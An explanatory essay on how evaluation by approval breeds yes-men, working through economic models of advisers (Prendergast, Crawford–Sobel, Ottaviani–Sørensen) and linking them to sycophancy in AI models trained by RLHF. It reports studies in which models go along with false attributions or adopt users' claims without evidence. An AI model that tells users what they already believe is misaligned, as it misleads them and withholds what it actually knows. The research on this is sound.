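# Yes-men: why experts trained or paid on approval shift their advice toward the principal's beliefs

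## Experts, evaluators and training by approval

A yes-man is an adviser who tells people what they already believe. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied how the way an organisation pays and promotes its experts can lead them to give such advice, even when nobody involved is weak or dishonest by nature. Researchers have since described the same pattern, which they call sycophancy, in AI systems trained on human approval.

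A manager thinks a project has an 80 per cent chance of success. She asks for an assessment from an adviser whose standing in the firm depends on what she thinks of it. His market study has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and it comes out against the project. If he reports this and she believes him, her estimate falls to about 63 per cent by Bayes' rule. If he reports a favourable result instead, her estimate rises to about 90 per cent, when the real result should have lowered it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar effect for chatbots. When a system picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis, and the user takes them for independent evidence, the user becomes more confident without learning anything about the world. A mistaken belief about where the examples came from is enough to cause this, even without wishful thinking.

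A manager who understands the adviser's position will not make that mistake. She expects a favourable report whatever the study found, so she ignores the report and stays at 80 per cent. She learns nothing from the study, but she does not form a false belief. Economists usually assume a wary listener like her, so in their models the harm from flattery is lost information.

In these models, the manager is the principal, the person or body that receives the advice and acts on it. The adviser is the expert, and whoever judges the advice is the evaluator. Here the manager is also the evaluator, but elsewhere the evaluator may be a supervisor, the market or a paid rater. The manager's 80 per cent is her prior, her belief before she hears the advice. The study is the expert's private signal, a piece of information that only he sees and that reflects the truth with some noise.

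### Two ways for advice to go wrong

The older worry about experts is that they want something. An adviser who would run the project himself may favour it in cases where the firm would do better without it. The gap between the decision the expert wants and the one that is best for the principal is his own bias. (For an AI system, "wants" is shorthand for the outcomes toward which its training has left it steering.)

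Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a biased expert can tell a principal when he can say anything without penalty and she cannot check it. In the usual worked version, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The principal wants her decision to equal that number, and the expert wants it to be higher by an amount b, which both of them know. He cannot credibly report the exact number, because if she believed his figure he would add b to it. He can credibly say "low" or "high" if the line between them is at 1/2 − 2b, where he is indifferent between the two resulting decisions, as a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives. With b = 0.1, the line is at 0.3, the principal chooses 0.15 when she hears "low" and 0.65 when she hears "high", and the expert cannot credibly use more than two messages. With b = 0.05, he can use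 three. Once b reaches 1/4, she does best to ignore him. The expert can therefore communicate less as his interests move further from the principal's. The vagueness hurts him too, because with these payoffs both parties prefer the more informative outcome, as Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*.

The adviser in the opening case may have no bias of this kind and may not care whether the project goes ahead. His report leans toward success because the manager expects success, and it would have leaned toward failure if she had been a pessimist. This is a pull toward the prior, a distortion of advice toward what the principal or evaluator already believes. It is also called pandering, though economists use that word more widely. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an agent who recommends one of several projects to a principal who may reject them all, and who gives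 no weight to what she would gain by rejecting them. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive to her, he steers her toward the project that looks better, even where both of them would be better off with another. Unlike the yes-man, who wants the principal to think well of him, this agent panders to get a project accepted.

### Approval training in four steps

Approval training adjusts an AI model to produce answers people rate highly. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a compact mathematical statement of RLHF.

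Training by approval begins with a rater reading two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. Crowd-workers have typically made these choices (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*), although developers also use judgments generated by other AI models.

The developer then fits a reward model to the choices. This is a second model that gives every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the fitting procedure looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is

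1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

When two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to prefer either one. With a lead of one point, raters prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time, and with a lead of two points, about 88 per cent.

In the third step, the developer trains the AI system itself to produce answers that score highly. Without constraints, this training could push the system toward strange text that happens to score well.

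The fourth step is therefore a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty applies during training, so one objective covers both steps: the average score minus 1/β times the distance between the new distribution of answers and the old one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. In the idealised case, the new probability of each answer is its old probability multiplied by exp(β r(x, y)), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by one point, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one become about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and about 7.4 to 1 at β = 2.

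A developer can also skip the third and fourth steps and use the reward model without further training. In this method, called best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N candidate answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest score. Increasing N has much the same effect as increasing β.

In this arrangement the AI system is the expert, the user is the principal and the rater is the evaluator. The rater chooses between two answers before anyone has acted on them and does not bear the consequences. Truth raises an answer's score only to the extent that raters recognise it and prefer the answer for that reason. Developers can replace the rater with a program where correctness can be checked automatically, as with unit tests for software or a proof checker for mathematics, but most advice has no such check.

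### What counts as sycophancy

The word "sycophancy" comes from the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and its historical sense implies calculated insincerity for personal gain. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that this sense assumes human agency and motives. For AI systems, the word is better used to describe behaviour.

Definitions of sycophancy have varied. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces them from AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who do whatever makes you happy in the short term, through Perez and colleagues' 2022 observation of language models repeating back a user's preferred answers. Only the repeated answers can be measured directly, because they are an output, while Cotra's description concerns an aim. The best definition for this report is close to the one Shapira and colleagues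 use: sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to endorse the user's stated or implied view when accuracy or sound judgment would not support it. Some authors extend the term to emotional validation, excessive praise or a reluctance to push back, even where there is no factual error.

A system that agrees with a false belief may be sycophantic, or it may simply not know better. To separate the two, Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems whose authors the AI assistants could name when asked, then requested an analysis of each poem while crediting it to the wrong poet. The assistants, all models of 2023 or earlier, frequently went along with the false attribution. Ignorance cannot explain this, since they could name the right poets. The definition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* likewise excludes errors that arise even when the user signals no view, counting them as failures of competence.

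Reasonable updating is harder to distinguish from sycophancy, because what a user says is itself evidence that a good expert should take into account. Suppose a system gives 90 per cent to its answer on a yes-or-no question, and a user who is right on such questions six times in ten disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the system should lower its probability to about 86 per cent. If it abandons its answer, it has moved much further than the remark justifies. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to measure this excess. They asked models for a probability under three conditions: with the evidence alone, with the opinion of an unspecified third party added, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. They count any extra movement in the last condition as sycophantic. The comparison is sensible, but it would mislead where users know more than the third party, for instance about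 their own symptoms or their own firm.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A system must give the same distribution of answers whether or not someone asserts authority over it, and different answers when the evidence differs. The first requirement seems too strong if authorities are sometimes right, but the second is essential because without it a merely stubborn system would pass for an honest one. Results on recent models support this. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for Sonnet 5, in a test where half of the suggestions were correct.

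The same experiments tested whether models defer to win the user's approval. The researchers told four frontier models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader of facts would, and the user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. They infer that factual sycophancy is largely a failure to weigh claims properly, and that observers have overstated the role of seeking approval. However, an unsupported claim moved the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. The result also doesn't rule out approval training as a cause, because if raters rewarded deference during training, the habit could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

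### Four ways of judging an expert

What an expert does with his signal depends on how he expects the evaluator to judge him.

The evaluator may compare the advice with her own opinion. The manager has no sales figures yet, so she asks herself whether the assessment sounds right. Judging work by opinion when there is no objective measure is called subjective evaluation. Prendergast (1993) argued in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that it gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisors.

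She may instead compare the advice with the truth once it comes out, as investors can do with a stock analyst. This may not make the advice honest. Even after the unfavourable study, the project has a 63 per cent chance of success, so an adviser who wants his verdict to come true will still say "success". Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, analysed experts who want to be thought well informed, and found that in their main examples such experts shift their advice toward what everyone expected beforehand.

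A principal may also hear two advisers and choose between them. Ottaviani and Sørensen allow that a winner-take-all contest might reward the adviser who says something different. Approval training resembles such a contest in form, since raters judge answers in pairs.

Finally, the evaluator may judge an answer by how pleasing it is. Tone and praise then count as well as agreement, so an answer can score well even if the evaluator has no settled opinion about the facts. The preference data that Sharma and colleagues examined favoured answers that matched the user's views, though they also favoured truthful answers.

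Approval training does not fully fit any one of these headings. Raters choose between two answers, but one rater may look up the facts while another goes by what she already believes or by which answer reads more agreeably. The theoretical results for human experts therefore apply here only to the extent that raters behave as each model assumes.

Approval training is attractive as a cure for the expert's own bias because, in the ideal case, a system that gains only from approval has no agenda of its own, and b falls to zero. But the people giving approval already have beliefs, so the training may remove the expert's own bias and add a pull toward the prior. If so, the principal may be worse off. An expert who only repeats her prior tells her nothing, whereas one with a known bias of 0.1 can still tell her whether the truth is above or below 0.3.

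## Prendergast's model: pay that depends on the supervisor's opinion

In Prendergast's model, a firm wants a worker to find something out. The worker has no bias of his own, but the task takes effort, and he won't make the effort unless his pay depends on how well he does. This pay scheme makes him want to conform, even if he doesn't enjoy pleasing his supervisor and his supervisor doesn't enjoy agreement.

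### Why the firm falls back on an opinion

The firm could pay the worker for accuracy if it could compare his answer with the truth, but often it can't when his pay is due. It may take ten years to learn whether a study of where to build a factory was right, and by then many other things will have affected the result. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022) sets out the usual assumptions for such jobs: the firm cannot observe the worker's effort or the project's performance, and cannot write either into a contract. The firm and the worker each form a private opinion of how the project went, and pay has to depend on such opinions.

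*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, restates the basic model. A boss needs to estimate a number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can work to get a noisy signal of it, and the harder he works, the less noisy the signal is. The boss also has her own estimate, which is noisier than his. If nobody will ever learn anything more about the number, she can only reward him according to how close his estimate comes to hers.

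This scheme is reasonable up to a point. The worker and the supervisor are estimating the same quantity, so a careful worker's estimate will on average be closer to hers than a careless worker's. Suppose her estimate has an error variance (the average squared error) of 3. If the worker's errors are independent of hers, the average squared gap between their estimates is 4 when his error variance is 1, and 12 when it is 9. She can therefore detect carelessness, at least on average, without learning the truth.

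The scheme becomes a problem when the worker can learn something about the supervisor's estimate from her remarks in meetings and her earlier decisions. It pays him for giving an estimate close to hers, which he can do by studying either the problem or her opinion. Time spent studying her opinion is wasted from her point of view, since she already knows it, but the scheme still rewards it.

In Prendergast's model, the worker leans toward the supervisor's opinion because his bonus depends on it. He does so even if she is certain of his ability and never audits his work. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) attributes to Prendergast a subordinate who fears that an unwelcome finding will make the principal doubt his competence, or provoke an audit of his reasoning that reduces his political capital. These fears are plausible, but the argument from effort pay does not depend on them. *Dysmemic Pressure*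 also uses the theory to explain why subordinates systematically deceive executives. That goes further than the model warrants, because a supervisor who understands the pay scheme loses information but does not form a false belief.

### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from Prendergast. A supervisor needs to know how many months a product will take to develop. Before she or the worker finds anything out, every figure is equally likely.

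- The worker's study gives a figure s, with an error variance of 1. He is typically off by about a month.
- The supervisor's opinion m has an error variance of 3, so she is typically off by about 1.7 months. This is her prior.
- The worker has an impression z of her opinion. It equals m plus noise with a variance of 1.

All the errors are independent and normally distributed. The worker loses pay in proportion to the squared gap between his report and m.

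Suppose his study gives 10 months and his impression is that she expects 15. His best estimate should use both figures, because her opinion is informative too. His impression, z, differs from the truth by her error plus the noise in his impression, which together have a variance of 4. His study has a variance of 1, so he should give it four times the weight. His best estimate is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11 months.

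But his pay depends on her opinion, m, and not on the truth. His impression z differs from m with an error variance of only 1, while his study s differs from m by his own error plus hers, with a variance of 4. The weights therefore reverse. His best guess of her opinion is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 15 = 14 months, and he reports that. Some deference was justified, since a sincere adviser would also have given her view a weight of 0.2, but the pay scheme raises that weight to 0.8.

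A supervisor who knows all this can try to work back from the report to the worker's finding. Suppose her actual opinion is 14.5. She subtracts her own share from the report and rescales the rest, which gives (14 − 0.8 × 14.5) / 0.2 = 12. The worker actually found 10. She gets it wrong because she does not know that he took her opinion to be 15, and her correction multiplies his half-month error by four. In general, she recovers s plus four times the error in his impression of her opinion. As an estimate of the truth, the recovered figure has an error variance of 1 + 16 = 17, compared with 1 for the study itself.

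Combining independent estimates means adding their precisions, which are the inverses of their variances. Without advice, the variance of her estimate is 3. An honest report of s lowers it to 1 / (1/3 + 1/1) = 0.75, but the yes-man's report lowers it only to 1 / (1/3 + 1/17) = 2.55. The pay scheme therefore loses four-fifths of the reduction in variance that an honest report would have given her.

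In this example, the supervisor's correction never changes her estimate, whatever the signals are. A naive supervisor who took the report for an honest finding would give it a weight of 0.75 and her own opinion 0.25, which yields 14.1 months. The sophisticated supervisor gives her recovered figure of 12 a weight of 0.15 and her own opinion 0.85, which also yields 14.1. They differ only in confidence, because the naive supervisor believes that her remaining error variance is 0.75 when it is really 2.55. The naive supervisor also sees reports that are on average much closer to her opinion (a squared gap of 0.8) than an honest worker's would be (a squared gap of 4). She may take this agreement for skill, though she would find it suspicious if she knew how noisy her own opinions were.

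The supervisor loses more when the worker can guess her opinion more accurately. If his impression of it has noise of variance n, he puts a weight of n / (n + 4) on his own study, and the figure she recovers has an error variance of 1 + 16/n.

| Noise in the worker's impression of her opinion (variance) | Weight on his own study | Error variance of the figure she recovers | Her final uncertainty |
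|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (he knows it exactly) | 0 | no information | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 65 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 17 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.2 |
| unlimited (he knows nothing of it) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

A worker who knows nothing about the supervisor's opinion reports his finding honestly, because his best guess of the truth is also his best guess of what she believes. But if a worker knows her opinion exactly, he repeats it and adds no information.

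### Effort and honesty

Knowing something of the supervisor's opinion makes the worker less diligent as well as less honest. If he knows nothing about m, a small reduction in the error variance of his study reduces the expected squared gap by the same amount, and his pay rises accordingly. If he has an impression of m with variance 1, the same improvement reduces the expected squared gap by only 4 per cent as much (the square of the weight on his study). To restore his incentive to improve the study, the firm would have to make his pay 25 times as sensitive to the gap.

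A larger bonus would not make him more honest, since his best report stays at 14 whatever the bonus. It would also increase his gain from learning what the supervisor thinks. A small reduction in the noise in his impression of the supervisor's opinion is worth 0.64 on the same scale, sixteen times the return on improving the study. A firm that raises the bonus to get better research may therefore get reports that match the supervisor's opinion more closely instead.

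The firm can instead pay a flat salary that doesn't depend on how close the worker's report is to the supervisor's opinion. The worker then gains nothing by shading his report, so he may as well tell the truth, but he also has no reason to work hard. Prendergast found that firms may do best to forgo incentive contracts because those contracts encourage shading. In the example, the yes-man's careful study is worth no more to the supervisor than an honest report with an error variance of 17, and it leaves her own error variance at 2.55. If a salaried worker who takes a quick look at the question has an error variance of 10, his honest report leaves hers at 2.31, and no one has to do a careful study.

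The trade-off is milder when workers dislike misreporting. Suppose the worker's discomfort is proportional to the squared distance between his report and his finding. If this discomfort is as strong as the pay incentive, he gives his own study a weight of 0.6, and the supervisor, after correcting for the rest, ends at 0.98. If the pay incentive is three times as strong, she ends at 1.56, and at nine times as strong, 2.15. Moderate pay may then leave her with most of the information, while strong pay outweighs his reluctance to misreport.

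The losses in Prendergast's model arise even when workers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average pay. The standard explanation for weak incentive pay is risk. If pay depends on noisy results, a cautious worker demands a higher average wage to accept the uncertainty, so the firm saves money by making pay steadier. A risk-neutral worker needs no such compensation, so if risk were the only problem, the firm could give him strong incentives at no extra cost. The yes-man problem gives firms a separate reason to keep incentive pay weak.

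Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, reach a similar recommendation from a different starting point. Their supervisors have favourites among the staff, which distorts both pay and job assignments. They warn that having someone higher up monitor the supervisors' decisions can itself create yes-men. Prendergast's 1993 model of yes-men can explain why. If the higher manager has no objective measure of the staff either, she must compare the supervisor's ratings with her own impressions, so the supervisor benefits from rating people as she would. Prendergast and Topel expect firms to use indirect measures instead, such as making pay less sensitive to performance, attaching wages to jobs and following bureaucratic rules for rewards even when everyone knows that a particular outcome is inefficient.

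Prendergast also finds that the desire to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised. The example suggests one way this could happen. An honest worker's report reduces the supervisor's uncertainty by 2.25, from 3 to 0.75, while a yes-man's report reduces it by 0.45. If the wages and delay involved in consulting a worker are as bad for her as one unit of uncertainty, she would consult the honest worker but decide without the yes-man. Even when she consults the yes-man, her own opinion effectively gets a weight of 0.85 in the decision, compared with 0.25 when the report is honest. She may then look like an autocrat who ignores advice, although she is giving it the weight it deserves.

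### Keeping the opinion hidden

The table suggests that the supervisor should keep her opinion to herself until the report is in. *Why Yes Men* also concludes from the model that a boss should hide her estimate until the last possible moment, because if she reveals it before the employee starts work, she can no longer use this scheme to encourage effort. The post adds that a boss with several employees can reward each of them for giving answers close to the others', but she should then stop them from comparing notes, unless the benefits of teamwork outweigh the loss.

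The supervisor has to hide her view of the particular question, but not her general leanings. Suppose everyone knows that she expects projects to take two months longer than they really do, but the worker has no idea what figure she has in mind this time. He will add two months to his finding. If she knows her own reputation, she can subtract them and lose no information. This makes the requirement easier to meet, because few supervisors could hide their general outlook from people who work with them every day.

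Hiding the supervisor's opinion has drawbacks that the example leaves out. Her opinion may contain information that would help the worker decide what to investigate. It could also help him when he has to act himself. If he relied on his study alone, his error variance would be 1, but he could reduce this to 0.8 by also sincerely using his impression of her opinion.

*Why Yes Men* is mainly about why the bosses of yes-men usually make their opinions plain and encourage their staff to talk to one another, which is the opposite of what the model implies they should do. The post suggests that bosses may need to show dominance and the full cooperation of their subordinates, or that they may have bosses of their own who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. A boss judged this way gains from agreement even when it is empty, so she makes sure her staff know what she thinks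 while appearing to want independent views.

The post offers no data for either explanation, but the second follows from the model, since it applies the same method of evaluation one level higher. It also makes the remedy much weaker, because hiding an opinion works only if the person who holds it wants information more than agreement.

### Integrity contracts

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that the firm has to choose between effort and honesty. They show that under what they call integrity contracts, the worker both makes the effort and reports his information truthfully. The firm then achieves the first best, the outcome it would get if it could see his effort and information directly. They attribute the trade-off to the earlier model's contract design, not to subjective evaluation itself.

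A contract based on the worked example, though not Ewerhart and Schmitz's own, illustrates how this is possible. The supervisor writes down her opinion and seals it. The worker then gives two numbers, a forecast of the sealed figure and the result of his own study. His pay depends only on the forecast.

In the case above he forecasts 14 and reports a finding of 10. His pay does not depend on the finding he reports, so he has no reason to misstate it. He still has a reason to do the study, because it improves his forecast. Without the study, his best forecast is his impression of her opinion, 15, and his average squared error is 1. With it, the error is 0.8. If the firm deducts k from his pay for each unit of squared error, the study earns him 0.2k on average, and he will do it whenever it costs him less than that. The supervisor combines his finding of 10 with her own 14.5 and gets 11.1 months,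 with an uncertainty of 0.75, the same result she would get with an honest worker.

The single report did damage because the same number had to inform the supervisor and determine the worker's pay. If the contract instead bases his pay on a separate forecast of the supervisor's opinion, he can report his finding truthfully without losing pay. A contract that bases pay on m alone can remove the worker's reason to lie, but it can do little to reward honesty directly. A worker with a finding of 10 and an impression of 15 has the same beliefs about the supervisor's opinion as a worker with a finding of 14 and an impression of 14, so a comparison with her opinion cannot tell them apart.

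The worker then reports honestly only because he is indifferent between telling the truth and lying. If contradicting the supervisor is even slightly uncomfortable, he will shade his finding toward her opinion, since nothing in the contract discourages it. A slight preference for telling the truth would keep him honest. What he reports depends on which feeling is stronger, and small things in an office's culture could decide that.

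The contract also depends on the supervisor recording her opinion truthfully. Sealing it prevents her from changing it after she hears the worker, but if his bonus comes out of her budget, she can save money by writing down a figure he could not have guessed. The firm could prevent this by fixing the total bonus pool and paying another worker whatever the first one loses. Someone other than the supervisor would have to hold the sealed figure, since the worker would otherwise have to trust her to report it truthfully.

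She must also commit to ignoring the finding when she sets his pay, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. If he reports 10 when she believes 14.5, she may think he is mistaken and remember it when she next considers him for promotion. If he expects this, he again has a reason to shift his report toward her belief. A formal contract can govern this year's bonus, but it can do much less to control her private opinion of him.

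Even with full commitment, the worker still has a reason to waste effort on learning the supervisor's opinion, because the contract rewards the forecast and knowing her opinion better improves it. If he comes to know her opinion exactly, his own study no longer improves the forecast, so he will stop doing it and honestly report that he has found nothing. The supervisor must therefore keep her opinion partly secret to get effort, though not to get honesty. The required bonus may also be large, because the study improves the forecast only a little. In the example, k must be at least five times the cost of the study, which could be a serious problem for a cautious worker or for a firm that cannot impose large deductions.

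### Promotion contests and defiant workers

Many firms reward advice more through promotion than through bonuses. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins study employees who gather private information for an investment decision while competing for a promotion. This competition can turn them into yes-men, whose decisions agree too closely with the supervisor's preconceptions. The problem arises when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little further information arrives after the decision. Later information would give her something besides her own opinion to judge by, but it would not guarantee honest advice.

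Prendergast's firm may respond to the yes-man problem by forgoing incentive pay, but Nyman and Cummins find that a firm running a promotion tournament may instead intensify the contest, for instance by increasing the pay rise that comes with promotion. In the version published in 2013, they report that yes-man behaviour can drive both the strength of the incentives and the effort spent on gathering information either to zero or above the efficient level. A plausible reason for the high-effort case is that a well-informed employee can safely disagree with his supervisor, because his evidence is strong enough to outweigh her preconception. If this is right, the strength of a firm's incentives is not a reliable sign of whether it has a yes-man problem.

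*Yes-Men and No-Men* (Kim and Ryu, 2003) examines why a worker might follow his superior's instruction or defy it. He may follow it even when his own evidence points the other way, because the instruction contains information. This is the reasonable deference that gave the supervisor's opinion a weight of 0.2 in the example. But if only he knows how accurate his own information is, he may disobey to make others believe that he is able. An anxious or ignorant worker would follow the instruction, so others can take his defiance for confidence in his own evidence.

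A reader who commented on *Why Yes Men* had worked in places where disagreeing with management was more fashionable than agreeing, and suspected that engineers wanted to look cleverer than their bosses. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the theory well enough. Disagreeing lowers a worker's pay when pay depends on closeness to the supervisor's opinion, but it becomes attractive when his reward depends on how able he seems.

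### Whether competition removes the problem

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, objects to treating yes-men as a market failure. He argues that firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments face no such pressure, so the real problem is in government.

Bankruptcy is an objective evaluation of the firm, but it doesn't show a supervisor which of her hundred advisers was wrong about development times, and it usually comes long after she has paid them. Competition also hurts a firm only when it does worse than its rivals. If every firm in an industry has to judge the same hard-to-measure work by opinion, they all bear the loss, and the survivors are those that limit it at the lowest cost, perhaps by paying flat salaries. Block's point is stronger where firms can find a better measure, because competition gives them a reason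 to look for one and to copy it from each other. Government offices may well have less reason to do so, but this means the sectors differ only in degree.

Six years after the yes-men paper, Prendergast (1999) reviewed the field in *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* and found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but less evidence that firms design contracts as the theory predicts, and little progress in telling plausible theories apart. According to the survey, economists still knew little about the incentives of workers whose output is hard to measure, the kind of workers the yes-man model describes.

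## Ottaviani and Sørensen's model: experts who want to look well informed

Prendergast's firm pays for agreement with a supervisor because it has no better way to judge the expert when the bonus is due. If the truth came out in time, the supervisor could ignore her own opinion and check whether the expert had been right. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this check usually isn't enough to keep an expert honest, even if he has no stake in the decision, because an expert who wants to look well informed can still gain by misreporting his finding.

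Ottaviani and Sørensen call this situation reputational cheap talk. Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and that the listener cannot verify, as in Crawford and Sobel's model of the biased expert. Crawford and Sobel's expert cares about the decision, while Ottaviani and Sørensen's cares only about his reputational payoff, a reward that rises with the evaluator's belief that he is able.

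### The game

At the start, the expert and the evaluator share a prior about the state of the world, such as whether a project would succeed, and another about the expert's ability. The expert knows no more about his ability than the evaluator does. He receives a private signal, which is more accurate if he is more able, and then sends her a message. The evaluator later sees the state, compares it with the message and updates her belief about his ability by Bayes' rule.

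The evaluator sees the state regardless of what the expert said. In *Professional Advice* (2002), Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast this with Bengt Holmström's earlier model of managers' careers, in which a manager may turn down an investment to avoid a test of his judgment.

The evaluator also cannot commit in advance to a fixed rule for judging the expert. She draws whatever conclusion the evidence supports, which depends on how she thinks he chooses his messages. In equilibrium, she is right about how he chooses them, and he cannot do better by choosing differently. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if he would not gain by lying when she expects him to be honest.

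### Two signals and two states

In the simplest version, the state and the signal are each either high or low. An expert of ability t gets a signal that matches the state with probability (1 + t)/2, so it matches half the time if t is 0 and always if t is 1. Et is his expected ability.

If the evaluator expects honesty, a message that matches the state improves the expert's reputation and one that doesn't match damages it. These effects are the same size in both states. The expert therefore does best to name whichever state he thinks is more likely, and he will honestly report whichever signal he receives only if either one would be strong enough to outweigh the prior.

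Let q be the prior probability of the high state. After a low signal, the odds of high against low are

q(1 − Et) to (1 − q)(1 + Et).

He is willing to say "low" only if the first number is no larger than the second, which means that q is at most (1 + Et)/2. The same reasoning for a high signal gives a lower limit, so honesty holds only if

(1 − Et)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + Et)/2.

The upper limit is also the probability that the expert's signal is right, given what people know of his ability. He can therefore report honestly as long as the prior probability of either outcome is no higher than that. If a manager is 80 per cent sure of success and consults a study that is right 70 per cent of the time, the prior is too high for honest reporting.

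Suppose the expert's ability is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. His signal is right 60 per cent of the time if his ability is 0.2 and 90 per cent if it is 0.8, or 75 per cent on average. His expected ability, Et, is 0.5, and he reports honestly for priors from 0.25 to 0.75. The evaluator's probability that his ability is 0.8 rises from 0.5 to 0.6 if his message proves right and falls to 0.2 if it proves wrong.

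If the prior is instead 0.8, an expert with a low signal still assigns a probability of 0.571 to the high state. If he honestly says "low", his expected reputation is 0.429 × 0.6 + 0.571 × 0.2 = 0.371. If he says "high", it is 0.571 × 0.6 + 0.429 × 0.2 = 0.429, so he says "high".

After seeing a low signal, the expert also puts his own probability of being the able type at 0.371. When the high state is this likely, a low signal is wrong more often than it is right. It is therefore bad news about his ability as well as about the project, and an honest report would reveal both.

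The expert says "high" whether his signal is high or low, so an evaluator who understands this learns nothing from the message. The expert's reputation stays at 0.5 and the principal's estimate stays at 0.8. He no longer gains by lying, but he can't return to honesty either, because he would gain by lying again as soon as the principal believed his reports.

How much the pull toward the prior harms the principal depends on what she would gain from success and lose from failure. If the two amounts are equal, she should go ahead whenever success is more likely than not. The probability of success is still 0.571 after a low signal, so she would go ahead even if she knew about it. But suppose she gains 1 from success and loses 2 from failure, so that she should go ahead only if the probability of success is above two-thirds. Going ahead without advice earns her 0.4 on average, while honest advice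 would raise that to 0.5 because she would drop the project after a low signal. The pull toward the prior is therefore most harmful when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as when an engineer reviews a bridge that everybody expects to be safe.

Inside the range, honesty is possible but not guaranteed. There is always an equilibrium in which the evaluator ignores the messages and the expert has no reason to make them informative. At a prior of 0.6 there is also an intermediate equilibrium, in which an expert with a low signal says "low" 57 per cent of the time and "high" otherwise.

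### Findings that come in degrees

With two signals, the expert must either tell the truth or reverse it. Most real findings come in degrees, so he can shade them slightly. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that with such findings, full honesty fails for generic priors and payoffs. Where honesty does hold, an arbitrarily small change in the prior or in how the expert values reputation can end it. The result applies whenever the signal and the state together reveal something about the expert's ability.

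Ottaviani and Sørensen give two special cases in which experts report honestly. In one, the expert's signal is either exactly right or pure noise, and there are so many possible answers that any answer other than the one the signal indicates has no chance of being exactly right. In the other, every state is equally likely beforehand, so the expert has no expected answer to lean toward.

The development-time example from Prendergast's model shows how an expert shades his report toward an expected answer. Suppose the evaluator and the expert both start from an estimate of 15 months with a variance of 3. His study gives 10 months, and its error, averaged over his possible abilities, is normal with a variance of 1. She will eventually see how long the product took, and the closer his reported finding is to that figure, the abler he will look. He should therefore report his best estimate of the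 actual time, which is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 15 = 11.25 months. If she takes this for his raw finding and combines it with her prior, she counts the prior twice and arrives at about 12.2 months.

He has an incentive to shade his report even if she treats it as his sincere estimate. If he reported his sincere estimate of 11.25, she would work back to a finding of 10, but he wants her to think that he found 11.25. He would therefore report 12.2, which is the sincere estimate of someone who had found 11.25.

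Ottaviani and Sørensen explain this by the expert's fear that an extreme prediction will look as if it came from a noisy signal. Their *Supplementary Material on Reputational Cheap Talk* (2004) studies a class of models in which the signal alone reveals nothing about ability. In these models, the expert's best misreport lies strictly between his true signal and a neutral one, so he softens bad news without turning it into good news.

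These results describe what the expert would like to do if the evaluator took him at his word. A rational evaluator corrects for this, so her beliefs are right on average. They are less precise than if he had been honest, because messages in equilibrium are coarse, each covering a range of findings. In one equilibrium of the development-time example, the expert says only whether his finding is above or below 15 months. When he says "below", her estimate falls to about 13.8 months, and her remaining variance is 1.57, compared with 0.75 under honesty. She still gets 64 per cent of the reduction in variance that honesty would have given her, compared with 20 per cent from the yes-man in the worked example of Prendergast's model.

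Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) find in *Professional advice* that an expert can credibly send at most two different messages when his signal varies continuously in strength and has a particular, mathematically convenient form. He can convey the direction of his finding but not its intensity. The limit is specific to that form, and they construct a different signal that supports three messages.

The range of priors at which the expert can communicate also depends heavily on the signal. With two states and an expected ability of 0.5, the range is 0.25 to 0.75 if there are only two signals. With signals of varying strength, it shrinks to roughly 0.493 to 0.507, and no expert, however good his reputation, is credible if the prior is below one-third or above two-thirds. In the development-time example, by contrast, the two-message equilibrium exists however strong the prior is, because a normally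 distributed signal can be extreme enough to outweigh any prior. Reputation therefore makes advice coarser in all of these models, but there is no general figure for how much information the advice still conveys.

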